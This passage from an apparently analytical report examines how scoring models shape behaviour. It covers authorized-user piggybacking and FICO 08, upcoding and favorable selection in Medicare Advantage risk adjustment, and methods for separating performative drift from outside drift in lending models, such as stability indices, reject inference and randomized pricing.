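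To estimate how much an added account could raise credit scores, Avery and colleagues added an almost ideal one to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. The account dated from 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model the Federal Reserve had built to resemble commercial ones. Its scale runs from 0 to 100, and each point equals roughly five FICO points.

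| Borrower's own credit record | Average gain in points | Subprime borrowers who move up a segment |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 6.9 | 28% |
| Two or fewer accounts | 19.4 | 50% |
| Oldest account less than two years old | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two or more delinquencies in the past two years | 5.8 | 8% |

The account also moved 35% of near-prime borrowers, the next segment up, into prime or better. It helped people with little credit history much more than people with a bad one. At $1,500 an account, an extra FICO point would cost about $15 for someone with two or fewer accounts and about $50 for someone with repeated delinquencies, so gaming the score is cheapest for the applicants lenders know least about.

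These are estimates of what the best accounts could do. FICO ran simulations for a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against a credit repair company and found that adding good accounts rarely lifted low scores into the 700s quickly. The two results are compatible, since a borrower can move from subprime to near-prime with far fewer points than it takes to reach the 700s. Neither result shows how common piggybacking was. Avery and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible to detect in credit records, which don't distinguish strangers who paid to be added to an account from family members.

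### How FICO changed its formula

In June 2007 Fair Isaac announced that the next version of its FICO score, FICO 08, would ignore all authorized-user accounts. The company said it wanted to protect lenders from applicants who misrepresented their credit histories. Major lenders had pressed for the change, according to American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*, and the credit bureau TransUnion already left these accounts out of its own risk model.

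Lending law made it harder to exclude strangers' accounts from credit scores. Since 1975, a Federal Reserve rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to consider the history of a spouse's account on which the applicant is an authorized user, if that history is available. The Fed adopted the rule after women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders had reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. But credit records generally don't show which authorized users are spouses, so dropping all authorized-user accounts from a score to exclude strangers' accounts also excludes spouses' accounts. In a survey cited in the University of Illinois' *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007), 61% of the people who said they were authorized users were women.

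American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* reports that some lenders told Fair Isaac they couldn't comply with the law using a score that excluded authorized users of card accounts. The company consulted the Fed and the FTC and reversed its decision. It announced the reversal at a congressional hearing in the summer of 2008, according to the blog creditmama (2008).

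FICO 08 would count authorized-user accounts after all, but with new technology that FICO said would reduce the effect of tampering while still letting spouses and other genuine users benefit. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* says the accounts had much less influence in the new version than in older ones, where a single account could add as many as 400 points. FICO didn't disclose how it distinguished genuine users from people who had paid to be added. *Piggybacking to boost FICO scores* suggests that it may compare surnames and addresses, or flag cards with too many users, since some cards had as many as 100.

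Avery and colleagues estimated how much accuracy lenders would have lost under the original plan. They measured accuracy as the largest gap, at any cutoff score, between the share of bad borrowers who score below it and the share of good borrowers who do. Refitting the Fed's model without authorized-user accounts reduced this gap only from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points overall, but from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. The scores of authorized users in that group also fell by an average of about five points, or about 26 points on the FICO scale.

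People with thin credit records thus have the most to gain from renting a place on someone else's account, but the honest borrowers among them would also be hurt most if lenders ignored such accounts. In similar theoretical cases, Kühne and colleagues found that a firm loses accuracy when it drops an informative variable that customers can distort only slightly. The accuracy figures come from 2003 and 2004, before companies widely sold places on accounts. If many borrowers bought places, the accounts would predict repayment less well, and lenders would lose less accuracy by ignoring them.

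### Invented borrowers and online loans

Newer scores seem to take the same approach as FICO 08. According to Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, many scoring models now discount authorized-user accounts, particularly if the two people don't share an address or surname. Such a rule would disadvantage a student who lives away from home and has a different surname from the parent who added her.

Microblink, which sells identity-checking software, also describes a more serious form of manipulation, in which a fraudster invents a person and pays to have that person added to several established accounts. The invented person then has a credit history that would otherwise take years to build. This person will never repay a loan, whereas a real customer who rents a place on an account might.

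Phone-based lenders don't need a long credit history, so a fraudster can work faster, as a man in Kenya with 30 SIM cards did. Giving less weight to suspicious card accounts doesn't prevent this, because these lenders' formulas rely on data from the applicant's phone.

### Who could see the change, and who bore the loss

Subprime lenders knew they had stopped checking applicants, but they bore little of the loss because buyers could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within three months. The investors who bore the loss saw credit scores rising in the loan files. Before the defaults, they could have noticed that interest rates were becoming much easier to predict from those files, which was a warning sign.

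Rating agencies don't appear to have acted on that warning in time. Top-rated securities have a cushion because other investors absorb the first losses. Rajan and colleagues found that in the 2005 and 2006 pools, the size of this cushion had little relation to how badly a default model underpredicted losses. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for no-documentation loans by about 60% in November 2007, after lenders had made the loans. By then, an index of top-rated subprime securities, which falls when the cost of insuring them rises, was already dropping, and it lost about 45% in the eight months from July.

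If a borrower whose score was inflated by piggybacking defaulted, the lender that trusted the score lost money. Lenders therefore had a reason to complain, and Fair Isaac responded in the same year that piggybacking companies appeared. Its response also hurts genuine authorized users, whose accounts now count for less.

Fair Isaac could change its formula because the evidence it needed, such as a card with 100 users, might already be in the credit records. Investors in subprime loans couldn't recover the missing information by refitting their models. In the example with 100 applicants, a refitted model correctly predicts that 18% will default, but it can't distinguish the 80 safer borrowers from the 20 risky ones, so the safer borrowers subsidize the risky ones. Separating the two groups again requires the interviews, which cover their cost only if the lender keeps more than a third of its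 loans.

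## How Medicare Advantage insurers respond to the government's cost model

Unlike subprime lenders, which stopped collecting information that investors didn't pay for, private health insurers in Medicare collect extra information because the government pays for it. Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer covers the member's care. According to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by MedPAC, an independent agency that advises Congress, 55% of eligible people were in private plans in 2025. The plans will receive about $615 billion in 2026.

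### Payment by recorded diagnosis

If every member brought the same payment, insurers would profit by avoiding sick people. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, therefore uses risk adjustment, paying insurers more for members whom a model predicts to be costlier. The payment for member i is

Sᵢ = C × rᵢ,

where C is a base payment and rᵢ is the member's risk score. The score comes from a regression that predicts a person's medical spending from age, sex, a few other facts and the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. CMS fits the regression to patients in traditional Medicare and scales it so that their average score is 1.

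Suppose the base payment is $12,000 and a diagnosis adds 0.3 to the score, which is worth $3,600 a year. An insurer that records this diagnosis for an extra 10% of its members raises the average payment it receives by $360, or 3% of the base, even if its members are no sicker. Real amounts are similar. In a MedPAC example for 2022, Medicare pays $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if his insurer also reports vascular disease.

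Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than would have been recorded for the same patient under another payment system. Some upcoding is fraud, but some consists of accurate diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out. Those doctors mostly bill by procedure, so they gain little from listing every illness.

Insurers can be overpaid even when their records are accurate. Suppose 800 healthy people cost $10,000 each and 200 people with a disease cost $14,000 each, for an average of $10,800. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the disease in only 150 of the 200. The other 50 look healthy in the data, so the regression predicts $14,000 for people with the diagnosis and $10,235 for everyone else. If an insurer enrolls the same 1,000 people and records all 200 cases, CMS pays it an average of $10,988 per person, which is $188 more than the average cost.

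Insurers find diagnoses by offering members health risk assessments, often at home, and by reviewing medical charts for conditions that doctors didn't report. MedPAC estimates that in 2023, diagnoses found only in chart reviews brought insurers $24 billion, and diagnoses found only in health risk assessments brought them $15 billion. These diagnoses appeared nowhere else in the year's records of care, though patients could benefit if an insurer found an illness and a doctor then treated it. MedPAC also cites a study which found that after doctors joined corporate-owned practices, their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years, with no corresponding rise in the care those patients used.

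Competition pushes insurers to raise their members' risk scores. Each insurer bids to cover its members, and CMS compares the bid with a local benchmark multiplied by the members' average risk score. If the bid is lower, the insurer usually receives 65% or 70% of the difference and spends most of it on extra benefits such as dental care or lower charges. MedPAC illustrates the effect with three plans that cover the same people at the same $900 monthly cost.

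| Plan | Quality rating | Risk score | Adjusted benchmark | Monthly money for extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $923 | $15 |
| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $981 | $52 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $970 | $49 |

Plan B can offer more than the five-star plan just by recording more diagnoses. The government wants insurers to compete on cost and quality, but the formula rewards recording diagnoses at least as much.

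### Separating coding from selection

High risk scores in private plans may mean that sicker people chose those plans, not that insurers upcode. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by using the average score of all Medicare enrollees in a county. When people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average in each group may change, but the county's average changes only if insurers code the same people differently.

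Private enrollment grew quickly after 2006, but by different amounts in different counties. For every 10 percentage points of a county's population that moved to private plans, the county's average score rose by 0.64 points, which implies that the scores of those who moved rose by about 6.4%. If coding is the cause, the county average should respond with a delay, because scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses. By the second year of membership, the difference was 8.7%.

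Real illness could hardly explain this, since a 6.4% rise in a population's risk is equivalent to 39% of its members suddenly becoming diabetic. Geruso and Layton also followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and entered Medicare. The gap in recorded risk between those who chose private plans and those who didn't was steady before they entered Medicare and jumped afterward.

Risk scores in plans owned by doctors or hospitals were 16% higher than in traditional Medicare, nearly three times the effect in other plans. Doctors assign the diagnoses, so an insurer that wants more diagnoses has to persuade the doctors, which is easier when both belong to the same firm. Without any correction, the average effect across all plans would have cost the government about $10.2 billion a year, or $650 per member.

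### How MedPAC arrives at 14%

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay 14% more for private plan members in 2026 than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare.

| Source of the difference | Percentage points | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules, before selection and coding | −1 | −3 |
| Favorable selection | 11 | 57 |
| Coding, after CMS's deduction | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 14 | 76 |

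Favorable selection means people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. For example, the government pays an insurer the same amount for two people with the same diagnoses, but the one who rarely sees a doctor may be more willing to accept a plan with a limited choice of doctors.

MedPAC measures this by comparing what members who switched from traditional Medicare spent there with what their scores predicted. It then uses similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare to estimate how the gap would have changed since the switch. For 2023, it estimated that members would have cost 91% of the predicted amount in traditional Medicare, so payments were about 10% too high (1/0.91 = 1.10).

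Only about 26% of members have the records this method needs. Another 35% joined a private plan as soon as they qualified, so they have no spending history in traditional Medicare. MedPAC assumes that they resemble the members it can study who joined in the same year and are similar to them in survival and eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* gives a different estimate and warns that any remaining differences between the groups could matter a great deal. In MedPAC's favor, two recent studies found even stronger selection among people who joined immediately.

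For coding, MedPAC compares two scores. One is the ordinary risk score. The other uses only age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether the person lives in an institution, which insurers can't alter by recording diagnoses. The estimate is

coding effect = (private risk score / traditional risk score) ÷ (private demographic score / traditional demographic score).

In 2024, the average risk scores were 1.186 and 1.028, while the demographic scores were nearly identical at 1.004 and 1.005. That gives an effect of 15.4%, or 14.7% after including new enrollees, whose scores don't yet depend on diagnoses.

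This method attributes every difference in recorded illness to coding, so it overstates the effect of coding if private plan members really are sicker than others of the same age, sex and status, and understates it if they are healthier. MedPAC cites a study of laboratory data and medical records that found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Another study found that insurers reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often than traditional Medicare did.

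A year earlier, MedPAC had projected an overpayment of 20% for 2025. It now puts that figure at 17%, so half of the apparent fall to 14% in 2026 is a correction. New data showed that a revised risk model had reduced coding by more than expected, and that coding had otherwise grown by 0.7 points in the latest year, not the assumed 1.6. The remaining three points are a projected fall between 2025 and 2026, mostly because CMS finished introducing the revised model.

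### The dispute over the coding estimate

Insurers dispute these figures. Buck (2026) wrote a memo, *MedPAC*, for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage. It contrasts MedPAC's coding estimate of 10% with CMS leaders' estimate of 1.5% to 2%. But the 10% is before CMS's deduction for coding. After the deduction, which the CMS leaders' estimate already reflects, MedPAC's figure is 4%.

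The lower estimate comes from *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage* by Albanese and colleagues. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that this estimate applies the revised risk model to diagnoses from 2022, when insurers were still coding for the old one. It therefore assumes insurers won't adapt, and Adler and colleagues think it probably overstates how much the new model will achieve. MedPAC's projection starts from actual scores for 2024, the first year of the new model, but doesn't explicitly allow for later adaptation either.

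The CMS leaders and MedPAC disagree less than the memo suggests. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that comments on health policy, notes that both put the revised model's effect on coding at around 8%. Traditional Medicare would spend about $540 billion on these members, so the CMS leaders' figure implies a remaining overpayment for coding of $8 billion to $11 billion, compared with MedPAC's $22 billion. Using the CMS leaders' figure would lower the total overpayment only from 14% to about 12%, because most of it comes from selection.

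AHIP, the insurers' trade group, makes a weaker argument in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025). It treats CMS's decision to keep its deduction at the legal minimum as evidence that MedPAC is wrong. But CMS has chosen the minimum every year since 2014, however large the coding gap was, so the decision is weak evidence about coding.

Buck also complains that a new method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate for 2024 with no change in the program. Large revisions are a good reason to be cautious about any single year's figure, though the latest one favored insurers. Not all of the extra payments become profit. Plans have an average of $222 per member per month for extra benefits in 2026, a record. People in traditional Medicare help pay for those benefits without receiving them, through premiums about $175 a year higher for everyone.

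### The deduction and the revised model

CMS has reduced all private plans' risk scores by a uniform percentage since 2010. The reduction began at 3.4% and has been 5.9% since 2018. MedPAC estimates that it would have to be 9.3% to cancel the average effect of coding in 2026.

A higher deduction would still be the same for every insurer, however much it codes. Suppose one insurer codes exactly as traditional Medicare does and another codes 20% higher. After the 5.9% deduction, CMS underpays the first by 5.9% and overpays the second by 12.9% (1.20 × 0.941 = 1.129). Among the ten largest insurers, coding in 2024 ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. The deduction also barely changes the incentive to code, because the diagnosis worth $3,600 still brings in $3,388. After the deduction reached its present level in 2018, the cost of the coding it did not offset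 grew from $7 billion to $38 billion in 2023, partly because more people had joined private plans.

CMS phased in the revised model, V28, from 2024 to 2026. It drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers could easily use to raise scores, including those for angina. The insurers that coded most heavily had reported angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. Under V28, CMS also pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, so insurers no longer gain by reporting a more severe form. V28 puts less weight on information that is easy to change, as the robust rules in the Kenyan phone experiment did.

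In 2024, coding would have raised risk scores by about 18% under the old model and 9% under V28. V28 generally reduced this effect most for the insurers that coded most heavily, which a uniform deduction can't do. But the reductions also varied among insurers with similar coding. For three insurers, the increase would have been between 14.5% and 14.9% under the old model, but 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28.

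If angina patients are expensive and CMS stops paying extra for that diagnosis, insurers have more reason to avoid those patients, which is the problem that risk adjustment was meant to solve. Insurers can also report the remaining codes more often, as Goodhart's law would suggest. When CMS removed heavily used codes in an earlier revision, MedPAC found that coding grew faster while insurers adjusted. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, report that companies already sell training and AI tools for raising scores under V28.

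### Audits, chart reviews and the rules for 2027

CMS can recover money when a medical record doesn't support a diagnosis. Government inspectors audited diagnoses they considered high-risk and found that records didn't support 70% of them. Diagnoses of acute stroke were wrong 96% of the time, typically because the patient had had a stroke in the past. But CMS has audited few plans. It examined 37 contracts for payments made in 2007 and could reclaim money only for the patients in its sample, so it recovered just $13.7 million.

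A 2023 rule would have let CMS apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of a contract's members. The insurer Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025 on procedural grounds. CMS had appealed by March 2026. It has meanwhile announced that it will audit every eligible contract. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* proposes ranking contracts by how heavily their insurers code diagnoses, to help decide which to audit first.

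Even a perfect audit would miss much of the overpayment, because audits remove only false diagnoses. In the example with 200 cases of a disease, every diagnosis would pass, but the insurer would still receive $188 too much per member because the two systems differ in how completely they record true diagnoses.

For 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, meaning those an insurer hasn't tied to a record of a particular visit. According to CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*, the rule applies to care given in 2026 and makes an exception for people who switch insurers. When CMS proposed the change, it expected to save about $7.1 billion in 2027. Diagnoses from linked reviews and health risk assessments still count. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* says insurers might recapture some of the lost diagnoses,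 and the rule might impose compliance costs that a larger deduction would avoid.

CMS left the deduction at 5.9% and dropped a plan to refit V28 to newer data. The refitted model would have used diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, according to ASHE, an association of hospital engineers. The current model uses diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. Refitting a model to newer data can change scores considerably. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* refitted V28 to more recent patients in traditional Medicare, and average scores fell by 1.7%. Scores fell by 9.8% for an older model whose data were five years older. CMS (2026) expected the trend in coding to raise Medicare Advantage members' scores by 2.45% in 2027.

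### Losing the patients the model learns from

CMS fits its model to people in traditional Medicare, but more than half of eligible people are now in private plans. It also uses traditional Medicare spending to set each county's benchmark. CMS can't observe what private plan members would have cost in traditional Medicare, just as a bank can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

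Suppose 1,000 people have the same risk score, and their yearly costs in traditional Medicare would be spread evenly from $8,000 to $12,000. The cheaper half join private plans. Those who stay cost an average of $11,000, so CMS pays the plans $11,000 per member for people who would have cost an average of $9,000. If the next 250 people also leave, the average in traditional Medicare rises to $11,500, and CMS pays that amount for members who would have cost an average of $9,500. CMS still overpays by $2,000 per member, but now for 750 people instead of 500.

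Each prediction is accurate for the people who remain in traditional Medicare, so checking it against their claims reveals no error.

The real figures follow a similar pattern. By MedPAC's estimates, favorable selection raised payments by 9% to 11% in every year from 2015 to 2023, while the share of people in private plans rose from 32% to 52%. The effect may not stay that steady. As more people join, private members could come to resemble the average person in Medicare, which would reduce the overpayment. Or the people who remain in traditional Medicare could become less typical, which could increase it, since many of them may have extra insurance that covers their share of the bills and so use more care. In some areas, such as Miami and Pittsburgh, more than three quarters of eligible people are already in private plans.

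The overpayments also help attract new members, because they pay for the extra benefits that people in MedPAC's focus groups gave as their main reason for joining. Geruso and Layton estimated that removing the subsidy that upcoding creates would have shrunk the private market by 17% to 33%, compared with no correction. A coding advantage can therefore draw more people out of the data that CMS uses to set later payments.

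CMS could instead fit the model to data from Medicare Advantage members, and by law the minimum deduction applies only until it does. However, MedPAC considers insurers' records of the care they provide incomplete. Insurers' coding would also affect the value of each diagnosis. If every insurer reported a disease twice as often while costs stayed the same, refitting would reduce the payment for each diagnosis of that disease, and CMS could hold total payments steady by keeping the average score at 1. But an insurer that reported fewer diagnoses than its competitors would lose money to them, so each would still have a reason to report more.

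## Telling drift caused by the model from drift caused by the world

MedPAC can estimate how insurers' coding affects risk scores because it can compare private plans with traditional Medicare. A lender that prices every borrower with one model has no such comparison group. If defaults rise, the cause may be a recession, a new kind of applicant or the lender's own interest rates, and the records can look much the same in each case.

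*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) uses "performative drift" for what earlier sections called feedback-driven drift and "intrinsic drift" for drift with other causes, and notes that both can happen at once. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish two kinds of change in the data. In a covariate shift, the mix of customers changes, but customers with the same features are as risky as before. In a concept shift, the risk that goes with those features changes. Either a model's use or outside events can cause both kinds.

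### What the stability index measures

A bank that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default. In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, banks check whether their current customers still resemble the ones they used to build the model. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If group j made up a share qⱼ of the original customers and makes up a share Pⱼ of the current ones,

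PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) log(Pⱼ/qⱼ).

Suppose half of a bank's customers originally had scores above 700, and now 60% do. The population stability index is 0.1 × log(1.2) − 0.1 × log(0.8), or about 0.04. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The share of customers above 700 would have to reach about 66% for the index to pass 0.1, and about 74% for it to pass 0.25.

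These levels don't change with the number of customers. If the expected split is 50/50, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 60/40 about 6% of the time with 100 customers, and practically never with 10,000. The index for a 60/40 split is 0.04 either way. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) turns the index into a statistical test with known error rates. Such tests may be too sensitive for large banks, however. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that with 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects stability when a 50/50 split becomes 50.5/49.5.

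A more serious limitation is that the index covers only customers' features. In the earlier example of a lender whose default rate is 0.06 + 0.25p, the same kind of people borrow in every round, so the index stays at zero while the charge for risk raises defaults from 6% to 8%. A better index of features wouldn't help because, as *Explanation Shift* (2023) points out, a firm needs new outcomes to detect a change in the link between features and outcomes.

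When the index rises, you can't tell from it why. In the example of the insurer that charged more for red cars, half the red-car owners repainted their cars, which cut the share of red cars from 50% to 25%. The index would be 0.27, but it would be the same if a fashion for gray cars had caused that drop. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar problem in credit. If a new lender checks everybody's credit file for marketing, everybody gains a credit inquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

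### Mistakes that the records confirm

Once its loans have ended, a lender can compare its predictions with actual defaults, but only for the people it accepted. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 12%, and the true risk for self-employed applicants is 10%. Its first data set includes 20 of them, of whom four happened to default. The lender estimates their risk at 20% and stops lending to them. It gets no new data on the group, so refitting the model gives 20% again.

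If none of the 20 self-employed borrowers had defaulted, the lender would have kept lending to the group and learned its true risk. But if the true risk is 10%, three or more of 20 borrowers will default about a third of the time, and the lender would then exclude the group.

How much the records can reveal about rejected applicants depends on how the lender chose. Let a = 1 if the lender accepted an applicant and so recorded the outcome y. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" if

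P(a | X, y) = P(a | X),

meaning that among people with the same recorded features X, acceptance doesn't depend on whether they would repay. This holds if the lender follows a scoring rule that uses only X. Accepted borrowers with given features then represent all applicants with those features. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, note that logistic regression needs no correction in this case, though it still has to extrapolate to applicants unlike any the lender accepts. Boosted trees can't extrapolate in this way. If the lender fits them to borrowers with scores above 650, they treat an applicant with a score of 550 much like one with 650.

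Outcomes are "missing not at random" if the decision also depended on relevant information outside X. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same score, and staff reject 200 of them because of court judgments that aren't in the model's data. Of the 800 who get loans, 5% default, while 30% of the other 200 would have. The model predicts 5%, which matches the lender's records. If the lender then automates its decisions and accepts all 1,000, 10% default. Models of subprime mortgages failed in a similar way after lenders stopped interviewing applicants.

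Kozodoi and colleagues had rare data on how large such errors can be. Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the usual way. The researchers also simulated a lender that refitted its model 500 times to the borrowers it had accepted. Of the loans the model would approve, 1.4% were bad when they tested it on past borrowers and 21% were bad when they tested it on new applicants.

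### Guessing the missing outcomes or paying for them

Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid and using those estimates to train the model. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several methods on Monedo's random sample. The table's last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepts the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Assumption | Bad loans |
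|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Accepted borrowers are a good enough guide | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | None of them would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Label them using the model for accepted borrowers | Its predictions hold below the cutoff | 24.6% |
| Give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | Recorded features explain who was rejected | 23.5% |
| Label a selected few, in stages | A simple model is reliable for people not too unlike accepted borrowers | 22.1% |

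Counting every rejected applicant as bad did the most harm. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so its bad-loan rates imply that roughly 16% to 27% of those it rejected would have repaid. Even the researchers' own staged method reduced bad loans by less than two percentage points.

The researchers got more benefit from including rejected applicants when testing a model. Their method gives each rejected applicant a random outcome, using the default probability from an existing score, and averages the results over many draws. This cut the typical error in the estimated share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. In simulations, it beat testing on accepted borrowers alone even when the existing scores were badly wrong. But if the existing score wrongly gives rejected self-employed applicants a 20% chance of default, about 20% of them will default in the simulated outcomes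 too, so the method can't expose the mistake.

A lender can expose it by accepting some of these applicants at random. Suppose it makes 200 loans of $10,000 to self-employed applicants, at a rate that covers a 12% default risk, and loses 60% of each loan that defaults. If their actual risk is 20%, about 40 will default and the lender will fall short by $480 a loan, or $96,000 in total. If their risk is 10%, only about 20 will default and the loans will more than cover their costs, so the group is worth lending to. The lender has to choose the 200 at random because staff who picked the most promising applicants would create a new selection problem.

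Testing all rejected applicants costs more because most of them may be bad risks, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) warns. To illustrate profits, Kozodoi and colleagues use an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, based on US figures. On those terms, if Monedo recovered half of what defaulters owed, it would have lost about $80 on each of its random loans, or nearly $160,000 in total.

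### Separating the effect of the price from that of the features

Even a random sample of borrowers shows only how they repay at the interest rates they were charged. Suppose a lender adds four percentage points to an applicant's interest rate for each payment missed last year, and finds that the default rate rises by five percentage points with each missed payment. At least three explanations fit the lender's records equally well.

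| Explanation | Default added by each missed payment | Default added by each point of interest | Total with a 4-point surcharge | Total with a 2-point surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the payment record matters | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both matter | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Only the interest rate matters | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 |

The explanations imply different outcomes if the lender halves the surcharge. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because everyone with the same payment record paid the same rate.

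Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove this in general. They want to know

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the expected outcome for a person with features x if the firm sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever its current model would predict. If the prediction is a fixed function of the features, the data can't identify this quantity without further assumptions. Recording the prediction and adding it to a regression can then make matters worse. In one of their simulations, the regression attributed everything to the prediction, like the last row of the table. After a change of model, its errors were larger than those of a regression that ignored past predictions.

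The simplest way to tell the two kinds of drift apart is to vary prices at random, so that people with the same features pay different rates. The results apply only to the range of prices the firm has tried. The trials in South Africa, Mexico and China show that lenders can assign rates at random in some countries, although Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation prevents it.

In the simulations, even slight randomness was enough, but they used 200,000 records and fairly strong effects. In the Mexican trial, changing the interest rate by one percentage point changed the default rate by only 0.083 percentage points. To detect an effect that small by charging two groups rates two points apart, a bank would need about 450,000 cardholders in each group. With a gap of 30 points, it would need about 1,900 in each.

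A firm that won't randomize prices can use its price bands to estimate how price affects default. Suppose borrowers with scores of 700 or more pay five percentage points less interest, and 9% of those just above the line default, compared with 10% of those just below. If the two groups are otherwise alike, each extra point of interest raises the default rate by about 0.2 points. This estimate applies only near the line unless price has the same effect whatever the borrower's features. It fails if applicants pay to raise their scores to 700, because the group just above the line then includes many who belong below it.

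A firm can also separate the effects if its pricing formula is more complicated than the true pattern of risk. For instance, if risk rises linearly with the number of missed payments but the surcharge rises with the square of that number, any curve in the default rate must come from the surcharge. Boosted trees often produce complicated prices, but if a firm chose them because it thinks risk is complicated, it has no good reason to assume that risk follows a simple pattern.

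All three methods require the firm to store the price or prediction each customer received. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public data sets rarely include past predictions. Recording the acceptance rule and any exceptions staff made also helps, since these determine whose outcomes are missing. If a firm replaces its model all at once, it can use stored predictions to compare similar customers who paid different prices before and after the change, but the economy may have changed too. Running the old and new models at the same time, each on randomly chosen customers, avoids this problem.

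Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that predictions don't change customers' features and that one person's price doesn't affect another person's outcome. They advise firms to change models gradually, because conclusions about very different models depend more on such assumptions. Gao and colleagues' later method also relies on small changes, and it doesn't require the firm to model the whole distribution map.

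### Upstart's cautious model

Upstart runs a US online marketplace that uses AI models to price loans, most of which banks and investors fund. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), personal loans made between April 2023 and March 2024, or in the last three months of 2024, will probably return less than the company targeted when it priced them. Upstart expects later loans to meet their targets. It credits stricter lending, a steadier economy and better models, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

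In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's models approved fewer applicants and raised interest rates. The share of rate inquiries that led to a loan fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. (Upstart has since redefined this measure, which lowered the 23.9% figure to 21.0%.) In the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief technology officer Paul Gu attributes the tightening partly to real volatility and partly to the models' design and chance variation in the data. Chief executive Dave Girouard said the models were "maybe overreacting". American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that a Jefferies analyst found the explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market.

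There are other possible causes. Upstart had launched a new model in early May, and applications rose by more than 30% in the third quarter, partly because of marketing, so the mix of applicants may have changed (Upstart, 2025). Some approved applicants probably also declined the more expensive loans. That would be feedback, since the higher rates would have changed whose repayments the next model learned from, but the conversion rate doesn't distinguish applicants who declined a loan from those who were rejected.

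Defaults caused by the higher rates are unlikely to explain why the models were conservative that quarter, because most loans take months to go bad. Over a longer period, such defaults could affect Upstart's macro index, which estimates how much the economy adds to the risk of its loans. The index was about 1.50 in June 2026, meaning about 50% more risk. If the company estimates this index from its own borrowers' repayments, it may mistake defaults caused by its prices for a weaker economy and raise rates again. This loop is probably weak, because each extra point on the cost of a loan added only about 0.1 points to losses in the Chinese trial.

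Upstart is well placed to measure the effect. In June 2026 it held $540.3 million of loans it had made mainly to test its models on new products and borrowers and to help set prices. If it randomly varied the rates on some of these loans, it could estimate how many defaults its prices cause.

### When retraining hides the loop

Frequent retraining helps when conditions change for outside reasons and outcomes arrive quickly. The added data also reduces chance error. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, the model improved as the lender collected more loans, but never matched a model trained on everyone's outcomes. But frequent updates can fit noise. Upstart expected improvements in calibration to halve the unwanted monthly swings in its conversion rate. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) adds that each update can cause new drift.

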